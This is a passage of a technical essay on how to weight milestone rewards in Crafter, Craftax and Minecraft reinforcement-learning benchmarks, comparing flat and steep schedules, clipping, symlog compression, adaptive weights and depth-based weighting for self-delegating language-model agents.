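The score therefore favors breadth. An agent that always completes the same 11 of the 22 achievements and never the others averages 11 points, as does one that completes every achievement half the time, but the first scores 9% and the second 50%. The formula adds 1 to each success rate before taking the logarithm because otherwise a single achievement at 0% would make the whole score zero.

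In Hafner's experiments, the score and the return ranked some agents differently.

| Agent | Average return | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 5.0 | 4.3% |
| PPO | 4.2 | 4.6% |
| Random actions | 2.1 | 1.6% |
| Novelty reward only (RND) | 0.7 | 2.0% |

The agent with only a novelty reward had a lower return than random play but a higher score, because it completed a wider range of achievements. The returns varied a lot, so the reversals are better evidence that the two measures can rank agents differently than that one algorithm is better than another. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration* reports a similar reversal between its agent and people. After ten million steps, the agent averaged 14.9 points and had a score of 43.9%, compared with 14.3 points and 50.5% for Hafner's human experts. The paper attributes the reversal to a mismatch between the size of the rewards and how far the agent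 has to explore to earn them.

The score is itself biased toward rare successes. Going from never finding a diamond to finding one in 1% of episodes raises the score slightly more than going from 50% to 100%. A researcher who needs a reliable agent would probably disagree with that weighting. Hafner also notes that the score measures something agents only indirectly train for, which can change their ranking.

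Still, because this weighting applies only to evaluation, it can be steep without making training unstable or causing the agent to neglect easy tasks. A small gain in success rate on an achievement completed in 1% of episodes counts about 45 times as much as the same gain on one completed in 90%, compared with Craftax's ratio of 8 to 1.

### How steeply to pay

Minecraft researchers have assigned very different rewards to nearly the same list of milestones. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, describe the MineRL competition, in which agents had to find a diamond. The researchers roughly doubled the reward from one milestone to the next.

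In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict the results of its actions and then practices on those predictions. They kept MineRL's milestones but gave 1 point for each, to make the total easy to interpret. The agent also received a record of the most of each item it had held so far in the episode, so it could tell which milestones it had already reached.

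*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* stops at the iron pickaxe and pays for some events more than once.

| Milestone | DreamerV3 | MineRL | Agent swarms (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 | 1, up to 4 times |
| Planks | 1 | 2 | 2, up to 3 times |
| Stick | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 4 | 3, plus 3 for opening it |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Stone | 1 | 16 | 4, up to 3 times |
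| Furnace | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 32 | 20 |
| Iron ore | 1 | 64 | 4, up to 3 times |
| Iron ingot | 1 | 128 | 10, up to 3 times |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 256 | 30 |
| Diamond | 1 | 1,024 | not included |
| Total | 12 | 1,571 | 140 |

The diamond accounts for 1,024 of MineRL's 1,571 points, or 65%, and the first six milestones together account for 2%. In DreamerV3's version, the diamond is worth one twelfth of the total, or 8%. Craftax's weights are less skewed than MineRL's, since defeating the necromancer earns 8 of 226 points, or 3.5%.

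MineRL's diamond is worth more than all eleven earlier milestones combined, which total 547 points. Most of its other rewards are smaller than the sum of those before them. Strict doubling would make each reward larger than that sum, but the list repeats 4 and 32, so an iron pickaxe earns 256 points while the milestones before it total 291.

The caps in the 2026 reward solve a different problem. An iron pickaxe takes three ingots, and each ingot takes one piece of ore. If only the first ingot earned a reward, the agent would get nothing for the second and third, although it needs both. Paying for exactly three gives it steady feedback without letting it farm. If nₑ(t) is the number of times event e has happened by decision t, rₑ its reward and cₑ its cap, the reward at decision t is

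Σₑ rₑ [min(nₑ(t), cₑ) − min(nₑ(t − 1), cₑ)]

The bracket is zero once the event reaches its cap. The caps don't match the recipes perfectly, since the agent earns a reward for stone only three times, which is enough for a stone pickaxe, but a furnace takes eight more.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* takes a similar approach, with lower rewards for items the agent needs in bulk and higher ones for items near the end of the sequence. Its experiments suggest that where an agent starts can matter more than the exact payments. The same rewards produced very different results with three starting policies:

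| Starting policy | Total reward after training | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random | almost none | never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Trained on gameplay videos | about 13 | mined iron ore and made furnaces |
| Also trained on videos of the early game | 25 | made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

The same large rewards were available to the random policy at the end of the chain, but it never got close to earning them. The middle agent stopped at smelting iron, probably because it was so unlikely to try smelting.

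### When equal payments are enough

DreamerV3 reached the last milestone, finding diamonds, with a flat reward and no human demonstrations. All ten of its training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but by the end it was collecting them in only 0.4% of episodes. Its average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1 for three other algorithms on the same task. Every algorithm used the flat reward, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger rewards for harder milestones would have helped.

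The structure of the task helps explain why. Suppose the milestones form a single chain, and let K be the number an agent completes in an episode. It earns the reward for milestone k whenever K is at least k, so its average total is

Σₖ wₖ P(K ≥ k)

If one policy reaches every milestone in the chain at least as often as another, its average total reward is at least as high under any positive weights. Flat and steep rewards can rank two policies differently only when one policy reaches later milestones more often than the other but also fails early more often.

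Minecraft's milestones nearly form a single chain, except that the agent can make the furnace before or after the stone pickaxe. Every item on the list helps it get a diamond. Mining for diamonds is dangerous, with lava and enemies deep underground, but an agent that refuses to go down has no other milestones to collect, so in the inequality for going down a ladder, the return from staying safe, S, would be about zero. DreamerV3's agent also loses only 0.01 for each heart of health, so the penalty for even a fatal attempt is small compared with the reward for a milestone.

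Crafter and Craftax also have achievements that are not steps toward any others, which Hafner included deliberately to test how widely an agent explores. Each safe one that the agent has not yet completed raises S, so a dangerous milestone needs a larger reward to be worth the risk. Dangerous milestones therefore need larger weights in a game with many safe side tasks than in one where every achievement leads to the same goal.

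### What steep weights cost

When hard milestones earn much more than easy ones, agents may neglect the easy ones, as Matthews and colleagues' agents did with zombies. This is less likely with prerequisites, since an agent still has to collect logs to get a diamond, even if logs are worth only 1 point in 1,571. Side tasks such as growing a plant don't have this protection because no harder milestone requires them.

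Agents can forget prerequisite skills if the reward for them comes too late. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that its agent started with some ability to make wooden pickaxes, learned from videos, but apparently forgot it while reinforcement learning was teaching it to chop logs and make planks. The agent then stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes and never reached the rewards further along the chain. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy prevented this, and every successful version of the agent used it.

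Rare, large rewards also make it harder to tell whether a policy has improved. Suppose an agent finds diamonds in 0.4% of episodes, and a change to its policy raises its success at collecting logs from 80% to 90% without affecting anything else. A log earns 1 point under both MineRL's reward and DreamerV3's flat reward, so the average total should rise by 0.1. Over 100 episodes, luck with diamonds typically shifts the average by about 0.006 under the flat reward, which leaves the improvement easy to see, but by about 6.5 under MineRL's, which hides it.

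The same problem affects rankings. The MineRL organizers judged agents by their average score over 500 episodes. One extra diamond adds 2.05 points to that average, while collecting a log in every episode adds 1.

A large reward also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the game's code. Hafner and colleagues found that the original MineRL environment ended the episode as soon as the agent broke the diamond ore. The diamond sometimes fell to the ground before the agent collected it, and they report that many successful episodes therefore ended without the reward, so they removed the rule. Missing that reward loses the agent nearly two thirds of the total under MineRL's weights, compared with 1 point out of 12 under a flat reward.

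Steep weights can also favor riskier policies. For example, they can favor a policy that finds a diamond in 40% of episodes and dies with nothing in the rest over one that always makes an iron pickaxe but never finds a diamond.

| | Careful policy | Reckless policy |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3's flat reward | 11 | 4.8 |
| MineRL's reward | 547 | 628.4 |

The reckless policy would need to succeed 92% of the time to earn the higher average reward under the flat scheme, but only 35% of the time under MineRL's. Whether this lower threshold is a flaw depends on the goal. A researcher who wants the agent to obtain a diamond at all may prefer the reckless policy, while one who needs it to make tools reliably would not.

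Finally, results under different weights are hard to compare. Published averages for Minecraft agents include 9.1 for DreamerV3, 25 for VPT and 41.5 for the agent swarms, but readers can tell almost nothing from these numbers about which agent got furthest. Converting them to percentages of the maximum doesn't help, because an agent that completes everything up to the iron pickaxe, including the repeats, gets 92% in DreamerV3's version, 35% in MineRL's and 100% in the swarms'. If researchers publish the success rate for every milestone, anyone can calculate the total under whatever one-time rewards they prefer, which isn't possible from the average alone.

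### Clipping and rescaling

Some learning algorithms change the size of rewards before training on them, which can undo a designer's choice of weights. The simplest method is clipping, which cuts any reward above a limit down to that limit. With a limit of 1, MineRL's rewards all become 1, the same as DreamerV3's, and Craftax's four tiers all give the same reward. A designer who adds tiers should first check that the algorithm doesn't remove them.

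A higher clipping limit distorts rewards less, but it still affects the largest ones most. The PPO agent that Hafner and colleagues used for comparison rescaled its rewards and clipped them at ten standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 20, the limit would be 200, and a diamond would earn no more than an iron pickaxe.

Designers clip rewards because neural networks have trouble predicting numbers of very different sizes, the problem Zhou and colleagues ran into with many state tiers. Pop-Art is one way to deal with this without changing what the agent is trying to achieve. It rescales the values the network has to predict. As Hafner and colleagues describe it, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's weights when new extreme values appear, so that existing predictions stay correct after the change of scale.

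DreamerV3 instead compresses large numbers with a fixed function:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

The transform ln(1 + x) turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,024 into 6.93, reducing a ratio of about a thousand to ten. The network predicts on this compressed scale, but the algorithm converts the predictions back before using them, so the order of the policies stays the same, which clipping does not guarantee. The network predicts rewards and returns by assigning probabilities to a range of possible values, so an unusually large reward does not cause an unusually large correction.

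Compression makes large values less precise. Near 1,024, an error of 0.1 on the compressed scale is about 108 points, more than MineRL's first eight milestones are worth together. Near 1, the same error is only about 0.2 points. An agent whose predicted return includes the diamond reward could therefore easily miss a small side reward.

Choosing actions raises a separate problem, because DreamerV3 also gives the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices random. If returns are large, the bonus hardly matters and the agent explores too little. If they are small, it may dominate. Hafner and colleagues therefore divide returns by

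max(1, S)

where S here is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, averaged over time. Using percentiles keeps a few exceptional episodes from shrinking everything else. Returns with a range below 1 stay as they are, since enlarging them would also enlarge the noise when rewards are sparse.

This works less well with very steep rewards. While diamonds are rare, they fall above the 95th percentile and barely affect S, so the first ones can cause very large changes to the policy. If the agent later finds diamonds often and S rises to about 1,000, a side task worth 1 point counts as about 0.001. The bonus for choosing completely at random on a single step is nearly as large, at about 0.00085 with 17 actions.

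Hafner and colleagues removed parts of DreamerV3 and measured the effect on 14 tasks. One part of the model that predicts the game contributed most to performance, followed by the rescaling of returns and the method for predicting rewards and returns. The choice of weights is therefore hard to separate from the choice of algorithm, and a schedule that works with DreamerV3 might not work with an algorithm that handles large rewards poorly.

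### Weights that follow success rates

A designer can also let the weights change during training. In *CODE-SHARP*, described earlier, the reward for a skill is roughly 1 divided by the agent's success rate, up to a limit of 10. This turns out to be closely related to Crafter's score. If p is the success rate as a fraction, an achievement contributes ln(1 + 100p) to the sum of logarithms, and the slope of that function is

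1/(p + 0.01)

If the success rates are kept up to date, an agent that receives this reward for each achievement is therefore training to raise the sum of logarithms, which also raises Crafter's score. *CODE-SHARP*'s reward has nearly the same form, except for the limit.

The success rates that *SCALAR* reports for eating a plant in Craftax-Classic show what such rewards would look like:

| Agent | Success rate | Reward with a limit of 10 | Reward that matches Crafter's score |
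|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with memory | 0.0% | 10 | 100 |
| PPO | 23.9% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| PQN with memory | 55.3% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| SCALAR | 91.7% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Adaptive weights would correct the plant's place in the Basic tier for ordinary PPO, then lower the reward as the agent improved. They wouldn't help PPO with memory, because it never eats a plant.

The limit reduces noise. At a success rate of 1%, a reward of 100 varies between attempts with a standard deviation of about 10. Limiting the reward to 10 lowers this to about 1, the same as for a skill with a reward of 2 and a success rate of 50%. But the agent then receives an average of only 0.1 per attempt from the rare skill, compared with 1 from the common one, so a limit that keeps training stable also restores some of the incentive to focus on easier skills.

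Changing the weights also changes what the value function has to predict. As the agent gets better at a skill, each success earns less, so earlier estimates become too high. Hafner and colleagues make a similar objection to rescaling predictions with running averages. The total reward can also stay level while the agent improves, so a researcher would need a fixed score, such as Crafter's, to measure progress.

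The goal priorities in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration*, mentioned earlier, guide the agent without changing its rewards. The language model revises them every two million steps according to what the agent has achieved. They are part of the agent's input, while the game's reward stays flat. After ten million steps on Craftax-Classic, the results over five runs were:

| | Average return | Crafter score | Levels reached in the chain |
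|---|---|---|---|
| With priorities | 14.9 | 43.9% | 8 |
| Without priorities | 13.9 | 35.3% | 7 |

The priorities raised the return by only 7% but the score by 24%, as one would expect if most of the improvement came from rare achievements. This is some of the best evidence that a system can direct an agent toward harder milestones without rewarding them more. However, the language model needs to know enough about the game to set sensible priorities.

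Language-model agents raise a similar question of balance. Gandhi and colleagues train a model that can start copies of itself to work on parts of a task, and those copies can start more copies. The copies can greatly outnumber the agents working on the original tasks, and their tasks are often simpler, so they could dominate training. Gandhi and colleagues therefore give each attempt at depth d a weight of

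N/((D + 1)N_d)

N is the number of attempts in the batch, N_d is the number at depth d, and D is the greatest depth, with the original tasks at depth 0. If a batch has 10 attempts at original tasks and 90 attempts by copies one level down, the weights are 5 and 0.56, and each level contributes half the total. These weights depend on how common each type of attempt is, not how often it succeeds, but they also keep many easy tasks from crowding out a few hard ones.

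Gandhi and colleagues also use an extra reward only where the agent needs it. An agent that delegates parts of its task to copies of itself can earn a bonus of λ times the share of those parts that the copies complete. With λ = 0.4, an agent that solves its own task and has two of its four copies succeed earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. Starting more copies doesn't by itself increase the bonus, because the bonus depends on the share completed. The researchers used it for questions about very long documents, to encourage the model to delegate early in training. They set λ to 0 in the crafting game, where the untrained model already solved some tasks by delegating.
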